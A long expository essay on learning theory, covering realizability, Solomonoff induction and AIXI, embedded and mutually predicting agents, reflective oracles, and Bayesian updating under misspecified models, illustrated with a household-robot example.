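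A simulator could choose one microstate at random and run it forward, which is easier than averaging over all of them. But to weigh a hypothesis, the robot has to know the probability that the hypothesis assigns to the observed image. If 1,000 bits of that image depend on chance, a simulated image will match it only about once in 2^1,000 runs, which is too rare for the robot to estimate the probability by counting matches.

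A simulator would still be very useful for other kinds of learning. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) shows that learners can recover familiar learning guarantees if they have access to a simulator that approximates the process generating their data. This holds even when the process is arbitrarily complex and its outcomes depend on one another. But such a simulator is hard to get for a robot in a home.

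A large physical system doesn't necessarily take much computation to predict, because there may be a shortcut. For example, astronomers predict eclipses without tracking the Moon's atoms. The case for intractability is stronger for computers, which are common in homes.

Suppose a laptop on the kitchen table displays a random number every morning. It then applies a cryptographic hash function, a standard procedure for scrambling data, to that number a billion times in succession. At noon it displays the result as a row of 256 lights, each on or off. A program of perhaps 20,000 bits describes all this exactly, but the robot's processor can complete only a hundredth of the steps by noon. As far as anyone knows, there is no shortcut, so the robot can do no better than treat each light as a fair coin.

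The mixture bound limits the total loss of a learner with unlimited computation to 13,900, which is what coin-toss forecasts lose in 78 days. The robot loses 177 every day for as long as the laptop keeps running. It could easily store the true hypothesis and still not benefit from having it in the class, even though a programmer wrote every line of the laptop's code. Appel and Kosoy similarly mention simulations so complex that realizability fails even inside them.

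The robot also has to search the class. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) points out that the theorem linking learnability to VC dimension concerns only the number of examples, not running time. A naive version of the method behind the theorem checks every hypothesis in turn. At a billion programs a second, checking every 100-bit program would take 40 trillion years, and the physical law in the example above was 100,000 bits long.

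Some huge classes have enough structure to be learned quickly. Suppose a hall has 100 switches, and the light is on whenever an odd number of switches in some unknown group are up. There are 2^100 possible groups, but each observation gives the robot one linear equation, so after slightly more than 100 random settings it can usually solve for the group in a fraction of a second. But if the robot sometimes misreads the light, every known method slows down steeply as the number of switches grows. Programs in general have no such structure for a learner to exploit.

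### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, applies the short-laws idea with no limit on computation. It uses every program as a hypothesis and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^-ℓ, the probability of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. To forecast, the learner runs all the programs, discards those whose output contradicts the observations, and adds up the weights of the programs that predict each possible continuation. The learner's total excess loss compared with any program is at most about the length of that program in bits. Nobody has to choose L in advance, and the method covers both ways of treating the glass of water.

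No computer can exactly calculate the predictions of a weighted mixture of all programs. Some programs run forever without producing their next output, and Turing proved that no algorithm can identify all the programs that never finish. If a computer runs every program in rotation for longer and longer, the total weight it finds for each continuation of the data approaches the true value from below, but there is no general way to tell how much weight is still missing.

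AIXI uses the same kind of mixture to calculate the expected total reward of every possible course of action, then picks the best. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that AIXI is not even limit computable, meaning that no program can produce a series of guesses that always eventually settles on AIXI's choice. Ties give some sense of why. If two actions are equally good, their estimated values can keep swapping order forever. An agent that only has to come within some margin ε of the best can choose either action, and Leike shows that such agents are limit computable. Limit computability is still far from giving a usable algorithm, because nobody knows when the guesses have settled.

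Unlimited computation would not guarantee good decisions either. Leike shows that an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior makes AIXI misbehave drastically. For example, a robot's prior might put nearly all its weight on the hypothesis that opening any drawer ends reward forever. The robot would never open a drawer, so it would never learn that the hypothesis was wrong, even though its prior gave the true hypothesis positive weight.

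Thompson sampling does better by picking a hypothesis at random, with probabilities given by the agent's current beliefs, and following the best policy under that hypothesis for a while before picking again. Leike proves that the agent's value converges to that of the optimal policy when the true environment belongs to a known countable class. Its regret also grows more slowly than time if the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes. Realizability in a very large class can therefore support a guarantee about actions, but the proof does not address how much computation such a class requires.

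### What a time limit gives up

Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, also defined a computable version called AIXItl. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision, and it requires a proof that each program never overestimates its expected reward. AIXItl's expected reward, as AIXI calculates it, is at least as high as that of any program that meets these conditions. Each decision takes on the order of t · 2^l steps. If l is 20,000, the length of the laptop program, 2^l has over 6,000 digits. The guarantee covers only comparisons with programs that meet the time limit, so it doesn't cover a policy that depends on predicting the lights if the prediction takes more than t steps.

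Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior favours fast programs but sets no fixed limit on running time. In a simplified version, a program of ℓ bits that needs t steps to produce the data has a weight of about 2^-ℓ/t. The penalty for not knowing the true program is then 0.69ℓ + ln t. If the laptop's calculation takes 10^12 steps a day, running it for ten years adds only 36 to the penalty of 13,900 for the program's length. A slow program therefore takes little more data to learn than a fast one of the same length. But the robot must run the laptop program to get forecasts from it, and that takes 10^12 steps a day under any prior. If the robot drops every program that needs more computation than it has, it can compute its forecasts, but its class no longer contains the truth.

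### Specifying, learning and containing the truth

The essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* says that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis of greater computational complexity than itself. It quotes Kosoy's remark on the AXRP podcast that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity." But as the laptop shows, this limit applies to the hypotheses an agent can run. A robot can specify a more complex hypothesis by storing a short program that would take it far too long to run.

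A commenter on the essay asks when a learner needs an exact simulation at all. The commenter imagines a learner trying to identify a function that assigns a number to every graph, meaning a set of points with lines between some of them. Under one hypothesis, the number is the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another. Under the other, it is the size of the largest group in which no two points are joined. No known algorithm computes either number efficiently for large graphs, but a learner that can choose its own graphs can identify the function with one query. It submits a graph of n points with every pair joined, and the answer is n under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. The commenter concludes that the difficulty of learning must depend on the hypothesis class as a whole, not on how hard each hypothesis is to compute.

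The example is correct, but it covers only identifying the true function. A learner that knows this function still can't predict its value for a large, tangled graph. This matters for a robot whose reward depends on such predictions, unless the robot can stick to easy graphs.

One reply is that this point is correct but mostly immaterial, because outside contrived examples people rarely find a class that is feasible to learn but contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. According to the reply, it is "extremely implausible" that anyone could find a class that is possible to specify in practice, is feasible to learn, and contains an exact description of the real universe. This trilemma is the reply's basis for concluding that non-realizability is unavoidable. Specifying a class in practice, according to a footnote, means building the algorithm without already knowing everything about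 the universe. Designers use learning because there is much they don't know and writing in even what they do know would take too much labour, so the class has to be very broad and mostly uninformative.

This is a claim about plausibility, and its wording is appropriate except for "unavoidable". A theorem would need to define all three conditions precisely and cover every learning algorithm that designers might build. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) describes how an attempt at a comparable theorem went wrong. An earlier paper claimed to prove that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, but Guerzhoy objects that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about how inputs and outputs are distributed. Any repair would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the biases of particular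 learning systems. A theorem about "an exact description of the real universe" would face the same problem, because a proof that some members of a broad class are hard to learn doesn't show that our universe is one of them.

*Computable learning of natural hypothesis classes* (Harrison-Trainor and a co-author, 2024) supports the reply's exception for contrived examples. Some classes are learnable from a reasonable number of examples, but not by any computable learner. The known classes of this kind depend on an arbitrary numbering of proofs, formulas or programs. The paper defines natural classes precisely and proves, under mild assumptions, that any natural class that is learnable at all is learnable by a computable learner. This doesn't prove the trilemma, because a computable learner may take any finite amount of time.

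The third condition is also easier to meet if it applies to only part of the world. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* suggests that with enough computing power, a human mind could become realizable for a learning algorithm while the world at large remained far from realizable. An algorithm that works well only under realizability could then learn to imitate a person, and so indirectly acquire reasoning that works where realizability fails. Kosoy adds that literally emulating a brain would still take a formidable amount of computation, but a good enough imitation might not.

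Taken literally, the trilemma has counterexamples. Suppose a robot can only pull one of ten levers, and each pull pays a reward of either 1 or nothing. Its model class contains every program of up to L bits under which, with a probability of at least 0.99, one lever pays every time the robot pulls it during the next 1,000 pulls and the other nine never pay. The designers can write this definition without knowing any physics. If physics is computable, L is large enough and a competent workshop built the levers, the class contains an exact description of the robot's surroundings, down to the molecules. The definition sets only a minimum probability, so the levers don't need to have any exact probability of failure.

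Learning is trivial, and the robot does it without running any of the programs. It tries the levers in turn until one gives a reward, then keeps pulling that one. With probability at least 0.99, it misses at most nine rewards. Even counting cases where the levers malfunction, its expected loss compared with the best possible policy is at most 19 rewards out of 1,000.

The counterexample works if "feasible to learn" means earning nearly as much reward as possible, because here that requires knowing only one fact about the levers. If the phrase means forecasting everything the robot will see, the reply is right that the class is intractable. The exact programs also contribute nothing to the robot's success, since the robot would pull the same levers and have the same guarantee if the designers deleted all of them and kept only the condition on the levers.

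## When the learner is part of the world it has to model

A lever gives the same reward whatever the robot expects. Much of a home is similarly unaffected by the robot's expectations, but people notice what the robot does and adjust, another robot may be trying to predict it, and the robot must also predict its own battery and memory. A hypothesis class is irreflexive if it leaves out every world that contains the learner. AIXI's class is irreflexive because it contains only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and AIXI's own choices can't be approximated that way.

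There are three separate reasons to expect realizability to fail for any learner that is part of the world it models. The learner's memory may be too small to represent a world that includes it, something in that world may react to its predictions, or another learner may be modelling it in return.

### The size of the learner's memory

According to *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an agent larger than its environment can hold an exact model of it, think through every course of action, and keep in mind every way the environment might be. The essay argues that an agent inside its environment can do none of these things straightforwardly. For example, a household robot's complete model of the home would include the robot, so its model of itself would have to be as big as the robot.

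If the robot's memory has n bits, it has 2^n possible states. If the rest of the world has m bits, the whole world has 2^(n+m) states. Each memory state is compatible with 2^m of these, and the robot cannot tell them apart.

This count slightly understates what the robot can record, because it includes states in which the memory is wrong. A robot with two bits of memory can keep a perfect record of whether two cupboard doors are open. The memory and the doors have 16 possible combinations, but only the four in which the record is right ever occur. An exact record is impossible only if the rest of the world can vary in more than 2^n ways. A home can, since a single glass of water has far more microstates than the robot's memory has states. A Bayesian learner needs even more memory than a record-keeper, because if it doesn't know which doors are open, it has to store a probability for each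 of the four possibilities.

This argument hardly depends on the robot being in the home, since a computer watching the kitchen from another building would have the same shortage of memory. The argument is also about recording the world's current state, whereas realizability is about the hypothesis class, and a short program can describe a world with far more states than the robot can record. MIRI accepts that a small agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions, yet be able to work out their consequences only very approximately.

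A finite memory cannot hold a perfect copy of a world that includes it, because any part of a finite world has fewer possible states than the whole. Some fractals do contain perfect copies of themselves, but they have infinitely fine detail, and an infinite set can have as many elements as one of its parts. In a finite world, a robot can still store an exact description of whatever repeats. If a floor has a million tiles in a repeating pattern of ten, the robot can describe every tile, including the ones it is standing on. This doesn't help with the order of the books on a shelf, which follows no such pattern.

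Another reply is that a program can refer to its own complete source code. This does not require an endless series of copies within copies, as the following instruction shows: Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who carries it out writes down the whole instruction. Programmers can build the same trick into any program, so the claim that an agent cannot contain a complete description of itself is too strong if it is about the agent's code.

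Even with its own code, the robot may still be unable to predict what it will do. To find out what it will decide tomorrow, it may have to run its program ahead of time, and each simulated step takes at least one real step. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* argues that every universal predictor is "too slow" for certain tasks, including predicting some of its own quickest actions.

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) turns the memory argument into a theorem about an agent that is actually part of its environment. The environment is made of cells that each hold one of a few symbols. It is universal, meaning it can simulate any algorithm, and local, meaning every cell changes by the same rule, which depends on a finite number of cells around it. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white squares in which each square's next colour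 depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours.

The agent is an automaton, a finite group of cells with an internal state, inputs and outputs. Lewandowski and colleagues assume that over some fixed number of steps, the outside world can affect the automaton's internal state only through its inputs. They prove that the automaton then faces a partially observable MDP, in which it sees only part of the Markov state. The Markov state can take infinitely many values, because the pattern on the grid can be of any finite size. The automaton has only finitely many internal states, so there are behaviours it cannot produce. For example, an automaton with two bits of memory has four internal states, so if its input never changes, it cannot repeat a seven-day cycle. The environment may also need several steps to simulate one step of the automaton, in which case the automaton cannot follow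 events as fast as they happen.

The theorem holds for an automaton of any finite size, so extra memory never removes the limit. But the limit doesn't always matter for prediction. That depends on how much of the world's variety reaches the agent, as with the robot whose only sensor always reads zero.

### An environment that contradicts the prediction

Suppose a small computer controls the lamp in the hall. Each evening the robot predicts whether the lamp will be on at eight o'clock. The computer has a copy of the robot's prediction program and the same data, so it computes the robot's prediction and sets the lamp to the opposite state. The robot is wrong every evening. More memory or data would not help the robot, because the computer would also have a copy of the improved program and its data.

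Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves that a sequence like this exists for every computable predictor that gives definite answers. The program that produces the sequence is the predictor plus a fixed number of extra bits to reverse its output. Legg notes that the argument also applies to computing time, since reversing one bit takes almost no time. The lamp's computer therefore needs to be only very slightly more powerful than the robot's.

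A predictor that can learn every sequence produced by programs of up to n bits must therefore be at least about n bits long. If it were much shorter, the sequence it cannot learn would be among those it was supposed to learn. Legg also shows that a predictor of about n bits, plus a small logarithmic term, is enough. But that predictor has to contain the exact number of programs of up to n bits that go on producing output forever, which no general method can compute.

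The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this type in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to formalize inductive reasoning. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a short version for forecasters who state probabilities. At each step, the environment computes the forecast and produces an outcome to which the forecaster gave a probability of at most one half. The forecaster's log loss is at least 0.69 each time, or 693 over 1,000 evenings, whereas a program that correctly predicted every outcome with certainty would have a loss of zero.

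This is consistent with the mixture bound. The program that controls the lamp is computable, so a mixture of all computable forecasters would lose at most a constant on it, but the mixture itself is not computable. Sterkenburg points out that the mixture is therefore missing from the set of forecasters it is meant to equal. The argument also applies to uncomputable predictors. According to *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), one can construct an uncomputable sequence that defeats the universal mixture in the same way. A more powerful predictor could predict that sequence, but the construction would then apply to that predictor too.

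If the robot predicts by tossing a coin each evening, it can expect to be wrong on about 500 of 1,000 evenings instead of all of them. It can also use exponential weights to choose between the rules "always on" and "always off". With a suitable learning rate, it can expect at most 19 more errors than the better rule makes, and the better rule makes no more than 500. No deterministic method has a comparable guarantee, because the lamp can make any such method wrong every time.

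Randomising works only if the lamp's computer cannot see the coin before it sets the lamp. Even then, it restores only an agnostic guarantee. Legg notes that the environment can estimate the robot's probabilities and choose the less likely outcome, which keeps the robot's success rate from rising much above one half. A different program could still predict the lamp without error.

With access to its own source code, the robot can state the true hypothesis, that the lamp will do whatever the robot thinks less likely, but it cannot turn this into a correct forecast. Suppose the lamp comes on if the robot gives "on" a probability of 0.5 or less, and stays off otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong, because the true probability of "on" jumps from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises past 0.5. If the lamp instead came on with probability 1 − f when the forecast was f, a forecast of 0.5 would be correct.

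The argument proves that no computable learner can succeed in every computable environment. It doesn't show that ordinary objects behave like the lamp, and few homes contain a device built to contradict the robot's predictions. People and other machines are the most likely to act this way, since they can learn the robot's habits and may gain by making its predictions wrong.

### Learners that predict each other

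Suppose that each day the robot hides the biscuits in the left or right cupboard, and a child may open one cupboard. The child wants to find the biscuits and the robot wants to keep them hidden. Afterwards, each sees what the other chose. Both start out believing that the other always uses the same side, with left and right equally likely.

The child's best plan is to open either cupboard on the first day and then always open the one where the biscuits were. The robot's best plan is to use either cupboard on the first day and then always use the one the child didn't open. Neither plan is in the class that the other player considers, because each plan depends on what the other player did.

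On the second day, either the child or the robot, but not both, sees something it had considered impossible. If the child found the biscuits on the first day, the robot moves them, and the child finds an empty cupboard, which the child had ruled out. If the child missed them, the robot leaves them in place, and the child switches sides, which the robot had ruled out. Bayes' rule gives no updated belief after an event that had probability zero.

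Adding the two plans to the class doesn't solve the problem, because the best reply to the larger class is yet another plan. Limiting computing time leads to a similar difficulty. If the class consists of all strategies that take at most t steps per move, the obvious way to find a best reply is to run all of them, which takes far more than t steps.

The grain-of-truth problem is to find a reasonably large class of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that class. MIRI notes that realizability may be an unrealistic assumption in ordinary machine learning, but it is usually at least consistent. In a game, it requires every player's class to contain the other players' true strategies, which can be contradictory.

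Such a class would be valuable because, as Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993, Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game learn to predict each other if they give positive probability to each other's actual strategies. Their play then approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing only their own strategy.

Kalai and Lehrer also gave an example that works, which Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Two players repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Every strategy in the class cooperates until some fixed date, which may be never, and defects from then on. It also defects forever once either player has defected.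 A player who believes that the other is using one of these strategies only has to decide when to defect first, so the best reply is also in the class whatever the player's prior. But the example covers only one game, and the players have to know its rules.

Very small and very large classes of strategies are of little use. A class that contains only a single Nash equilibrium has a grain of truth, but leaves the players nothing to learn. The class of all strategies contains every best reply, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give positive weight to each member. Nachbar and, separately, Foster and Young proved several impossibility results for classes between these extremes. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, draw on Nachbar's work to explain the difficulty, using two players, Alice and Bob. Suppose that any strategy that does well against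 everything in a class lies outside the class. Then if Alice and Bob both use such strategies, at least one of them has an unrealizable learning problem.

### Reflective oracles

If the robot and the child's computer each try to predict the other by running its program, neither finishes, because the robot's program simulates the computer, which simulates the robot, and so on without end. In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced the idea of a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about such programs without running them.

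A program can query the oracle about whether a given randomised program, which may itself use the oracle, will produce a particular output with probability greater than p. The oracle returns yes if the true probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may return either answer at random. When a program might run forever without producing an output, the oracle distributes the missing probability among the possible outputs so that their probabilities add up to one.

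The random answers prevent the kind of contradiction that the lamp produced. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output "on" with a probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite of what the oracle says. If the probability were greater than one half, the oracle would always say yes and the program would always output "off". If it were less than one half, the oracle would always say no and the program would always output "on". The probability must therefore be exactly one half, with the oracle answering yes half the time. The program cannot exploit a sudden jump at one half, because the oracle doesn't reveal when the probability is exactly one half.

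A program can find a probability to any desired precision by querying the oracle with different values of p. Each query halves the remaining range, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth. A player can use these probabilities to compare its possible actions and choose a best reply. This calculation uses the same oracle as the strategies being evaluated, so the class of strategies contains its own best replies. An ordinary oracle for the halting problem would not achieve this, because it answers queries only about machines that lack it, and queries about machines that use it need a stronger oracle.

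Wyeth and colleagues show that the class includes every computable strategy and a best reply for every reasonable prior over the class. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players who use this class converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In the biscuit game's equilibrium, both sides choose at random with equal probability. Bayesian decision theory doesn't require a player to randomise, so Wyeth and colleagues find it surprising that such equilibria arise.

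Leike had already constructed a large class with a grain of truth and proved convergence for agents that use Thompson sampling in unknown games. Wyeth and colleagues say that a 2016 conference paper on the same construction did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which is about Bayesian players. They supply that solution. They also restate the result for unknown games, which is that there are limit-computable strategies such that, in any computable game and for any ε above zero, the probability that a player is within ε of a best reply approaches 1 over time.

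The strategies are only limit-computable, which means that a program's guesses eventually settle on the right answer, but nobody can tell when they have. All the players also have to use the same reflective oracle, which determines how their beliefs about one another fit together, and two manufacturers would have no obvious reason to approximate the same one.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider an agent without an oracle that uses Solomonoff's mixture to predict its own actions together with its observations. In the simplest environment they study, each observation repeats the action before it. If an adversary chooses the actions, the mixture may never come to assign this pattern a reliably high probability. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent's own choices would ever cause this failure. They also show that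 a rescaled version of the mixture does learn deterministic environments.

A version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle avoids the problem, because its own actions come from a program of the type it considers. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach and note that it has an anytime algorithm, which can give an answer whenever it is stopped and improves with more time. They say the approach's main serious limitation is that it needs unbounded computation.

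*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles in a broader theory of agents that predict themselves. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent's own behaviour, so the agent's choices can be evidence about other agents. Suppose two identical robots play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Under standard game theory, both should defect. An agent of the new type expects its copy to make the same choice it does, so it cooperates. Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning, because one robot's choice does not cause the other's.

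Meulemans and colleagues obtain a grain of truth with a prior that covers all computable universes and favours simple ones. They prove that the agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does nearly as well as it believes it can. This does not guarantee high reward, because an agent can keep a false belief about an action it never takes. The theory also has the same computational drawback, because its grain of truth depends on a reflective oracle.

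Wyeth and colleagues say they have solved the full grain-of-truth problem. A year later, Kosoy and Pathak said that finding a general and natural class that contains its own learner was still an open problem, despite the progress with reflective oracles. The two groups may differ partly because they expect different things of a solution. Kosoy and Pathak call a learner computationally efficient only if it runs in polynomial time, and the limit-computable strategies come with no such bound.

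Kosoy and Pathak also say that realizability works only when the agent is more expressive than its environment. Taken literally, this is too strong, because players with a reflective oracle can assign positive probability to the actual strategies of opponents as powerful as themselves. But a household robot has no such oracle. If its owners buy a second robot of the same model, neither will have the computing time to simulate everything the other might compute.

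## What Bayesian learning does when the truth is outside its hypotheses

A robot whose hypotheses are all false can still apply Bayes' rule to them. Each observation shifts weight toward the hypotheses that gave it a relatively high probability. The calculation is the same as under realizability, but a large weight no longer means that a hypothesis is probably true.

### What a true hypothesis guarantees

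In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the main theorem on the merging of opinions. It requires that every event with probability zero under the learner's prior also has a true probability of zero, and a grain of truth is enough for this. Under that condition, with probability one, the gap between the learner's forecasts and the true probabilities shrinks to zero for all events at once, including events that concern the whole infinite future. In Leike's example, all ravens are black, and a learner with a grain of truth becomes ever more certain of this, although it has only ever seen finitely many ravens.

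A prior that spreads belief evenly over all the possible biases of a coin does not meet this condition. If the coin has a 30% chance of landing heads, the long-run share of heads is certain to be exactly 0.3, but the prior gives that outcome probability zero. The robot's forecasts for the next toss, or the next hundred, still converge to the right values. Game theorists call this weaker property weak merging, and it is enough for most decisions. Leike shows that weak merging lets an agent learn how much reward its policy will earn, as long as the agent's planning horizon stays bounded.

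That result covers only the policy the agent follows. The agent's beliefs about untried actions may stay wrong forever even with a grain of truth, as with the robot that never opens a drawer. Without a grain of truth, its forecasts about the actions it does take may also be wrong.

### Three coin sequences

A simple learner shows how much the damage can vary. It starts from the same even spread over biases and updates by Bayes' rule. After h heads in N tosses, it gives heads on the next toss a probability of (h + 1)/(N + 2), which is known as Laplace's rule of succession. Its hypothesis class contains every process in which the tosses are independent and have a constant bias.

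If the coin really is of that kind, the rule works well. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the forecast is 701/1,002, or 0.6996.

Now suppose the coin strictly alternates, starting with tails. The forecast for heads is 0.5 after any even number of tosses, and 50/101, or about 0.495, after 99 tosses. Because the class contains no alternating process, the rule's forecasts approach those of a fair coin, which is the best description in the class. The robot never learns the pattern, but it never becomes confident of anything false about the next toss.

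The third sequence consists of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. The table shows the forecast at the end of several runs.

| Tosses so far | Run just ended | Heads | Tails | Forecast that the run continues | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 heads | 5 | 2 | 0.667 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 8 tails | 5 | 10 | 0.647 | 16 heads |
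| 63 | 32 tails | 21 | 42 | 0.662 | 64 heads |
| 1,023 | 512 tails | 341 | 682 | 0.666 | 1,024 heads |

At the start of every new run, the robot gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome of the run that just ended. In the run of 1,024 heads, its probability for heads reaches one half only after 341 tosses, and in the next run the delay is twice as long. A robot that always bets on the likelier outcome therefore loses about a third of its bets, however long it has been learning. Betting that each toss will match the previous one would lose only nine of the 1,022 bets in the first 1,023 tosses.

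### The nearest false hypothesis

For independent observations, there is a general account of where the weight goes. Let μ be the true distribution of a single observation, and let f and g be two hypotheses with prior weights w(f) and w(g). After n observations, the logarithm of the posterior odds is

ln(w(f)/w(g)) + Σ ln(f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ))

The log prior odds of f against g stay constant as observations accumulate. By the law of large numbers, the average log likelihood ratio approaches D(μ‖g) − D(μ‖f), where μ is the true distribution and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for one observation. If f is closer to μ than g by this measure, the log posterior odds of f against g grow in proportion to the number of observations n, so the odds grow exponentially. In a finite class, all the posterior weight ends up on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence, or on several if they tie. Robert Berk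 proved a version of this result for more general classes in 1966, under some conditions on the class.

A robot's observations are rarely independent. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) gives sufficient conditions for the posterior to converge when every hypothesis is wrong and the data depend on one another in complex ways. The main condition, the asymptotic equipartition property from information theory, roughly requires the average log loss per observation to approach a limit as the data accumulate.

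The alternating coin meets this condition, because any hypothesis with a fixed bias has a steady average loss on it. The doubling runs violate it, because the average loss of a hypothesis that gives heads a probability of 0.7 swings between about 0.64 and 0.92 forever. If the robot's only other hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.3, the odds favour 0.3 by more than 10^125 to 1 after 1,023 tosses. After 2,047 tosses, they favour 0.7 by more than 10^251 to 1, and by the end of the next run they have reversed again.

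adamShimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, quotes Kosoy and Appel as saying that Shalizi's was the best result without realizability that they had found for passive Bayesian inference, and that it relies on ergodicity assumptions about the true environment. adamShimi explains these as meaning, roughly, that the world's distribution eventually stabilises, and jokes that this will probably happen around the heat death of the universe. The explanation is stricter than the mathematics, since the alternating coin never stabilises in that sense and causes no trouble. But it is easy to doubt that a home meets even the looser condition. Children grow up, people move out, and the household changes its habits because of the robot. Long-run averages need not exist in such a place, and a robot with a working life of ten years would not see them if they did.

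### Why confidence is no sign of truth

Exponential growth in the posterior odds makes the posterior look decisive even if both hypotheses are poor. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, use an example with two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. With equal prior weights, the log odds in bits are 2(n₁ − n₀), where n₁ is the number of heads and n₀ the number of tails.

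Suppose the coin really lands heads 60% of the time. After 100 tosses, heads typically outnumber tails by 20, so the log odds are 40 bits and the robot favours 0.8 over 0.2 by about 10^12 to 1. After 1,000 tosses the odds are about 10^120 to 1. Yet the 0.8 hypothesis diverges from the truth by 0.105 nats per toss, about five times as much as a forecaster who always says one half.

If the coin is fair, the two hypotheses are equally wrong, but the robot still becomes confident in one of them, and which one is a matter of chance. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least 20 about 85% of the time, which is enough for odds of 10^12 to 1.

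The history of the odds reveals more than their current value. Over 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the odds between the two hypotheses return to even about 80 times on average, and each time the robot loses whatever certainty it had built up. If one of the hypotheses were true, the odds would return to even less than once on average after the start. Grünwald and van Ommen prove, for countable classes that meet certain conditions, that a Bayesian learner expects its own posterior to concentrate quickly. Repeated failures to concentrate are therefore evidence that the class is wrong, though they don't give the robot a better hypothesis.

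Bayesian learning also takes longer to find the best hypothesis when all of them are false. Suppose the two hypotheses are that a coin lands heads 20% of the time and that it lands heads 80% of the time. If the true rate is 80%, the chance that the 80% hypothesis fits no better than the 20% hypothesis after 50 tosses is about two in a million. If the true rate is 60%, the 80% hypothesis is still the closer one, but the chance is about one in ten. With two hypotheses, this only delays learning. In a very large class, there may be so many bad hypotheses that one of them always fits better than the best hypothesis by luck.

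### When the nearest model gives the worse advice

Even if the posterior finds the nearest hypothesis promptly, the divergence that defines "nearest" takes no account of rewards. Suppose that each morning the robot carries the breakfast plates across the kitchen. The ceiling light may be on, which doesn't matter, and the floor may be wet, which does. These happen independently, with the following probabilities:

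| | Light on | Floor wet |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Hypothesis A | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.7 | 0.02 |

The robot can carry all the plates in one trip or make two. One trip saves 1 unit of reward, but if the floor is wet, the robot slips and loses 100. The true expected loss from slipping is 2 units, so two trips are better by 1 unit a morning. The robot would make two trips if it acted on hypothesis B, but under hypothesis A the expected loss is only 0.1 units, so it would make one.

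A's error about the floor gives it a divergence of 0.041 per morning, and B's error about the light gives it one of 0.087, so Bayes' rule favours A. After 1,000 mornings, the log odds for A are about 46 on average, or 10^20 to 1. The robot loses an average of 1 unit every morning by following A, even though A fits its observations better.

Exploration would not help, because the robot sees whether the floor was wet whichever way it carried the plates and so has all the relevant data. Log loss causes the problem by penalising errors about a light that is on half the time more heavily than errors about a rare accident. Designers who foresaw the problem could let the robot learn about the light and the floor separately, but they would first have to know which parts of the home to separate.

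Inaccurate probabilities can also be harmless. In one of Leike's examples, the true probability of a 1 is always 1/3, and the learner always estimates it as 1/4. Its beliefs never merge with the truth, yet it predicts 0 every time, just as someone who knew the true probability would. A wrong forecast reduces reward only if it falls on the wrong side of a decision threshold.

### A regression problem that defeats standard Bayes

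Grünwald and van Ommen found a different kind of failure in linear regression, one of the most common models in statistics. In their example, the best hypothesis in the class is good, but Bayes' rule converges on it slowly.

The learner must predict a number y from up to 50 inputs. The true value of y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus random noise. The learner considers models that use the first p inputs, for every p from 0 to 50, with standard priors over the coefficients and the noise. All the models assume the noise has the same variance at every data point.

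In one set of experiments, this assumption is true, and the variance is 1/40. In the other, each data point independently has a 50% chance of being "easy", with all inputs and y equal to zero. Otherwise it follows the original rule with a noise variance of 1/20, so the average variance is still 1/40. The models are now wrong, but only about the noise. The nearest distribution in the class still uses the right four inputs with the right coefficients, and it gives the smallest squared error.

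With constant noise, standard Bayes performed very well. With the easy points, it favoured models with far too many inputs, and its squared error over roughly the first 100 data points was about three times that of the best model. It was also overconfident, with larger errors than it predicted. It eventually recovered, but needed much more data when the experimenters allowed 100 inputs instead of 50. They take this as a strong hint that it would never recover with infinitely many possible inputs. Grünwald and Langford had proved in 2007 that such permanent failure can happen, though in a more artificial classification problem.

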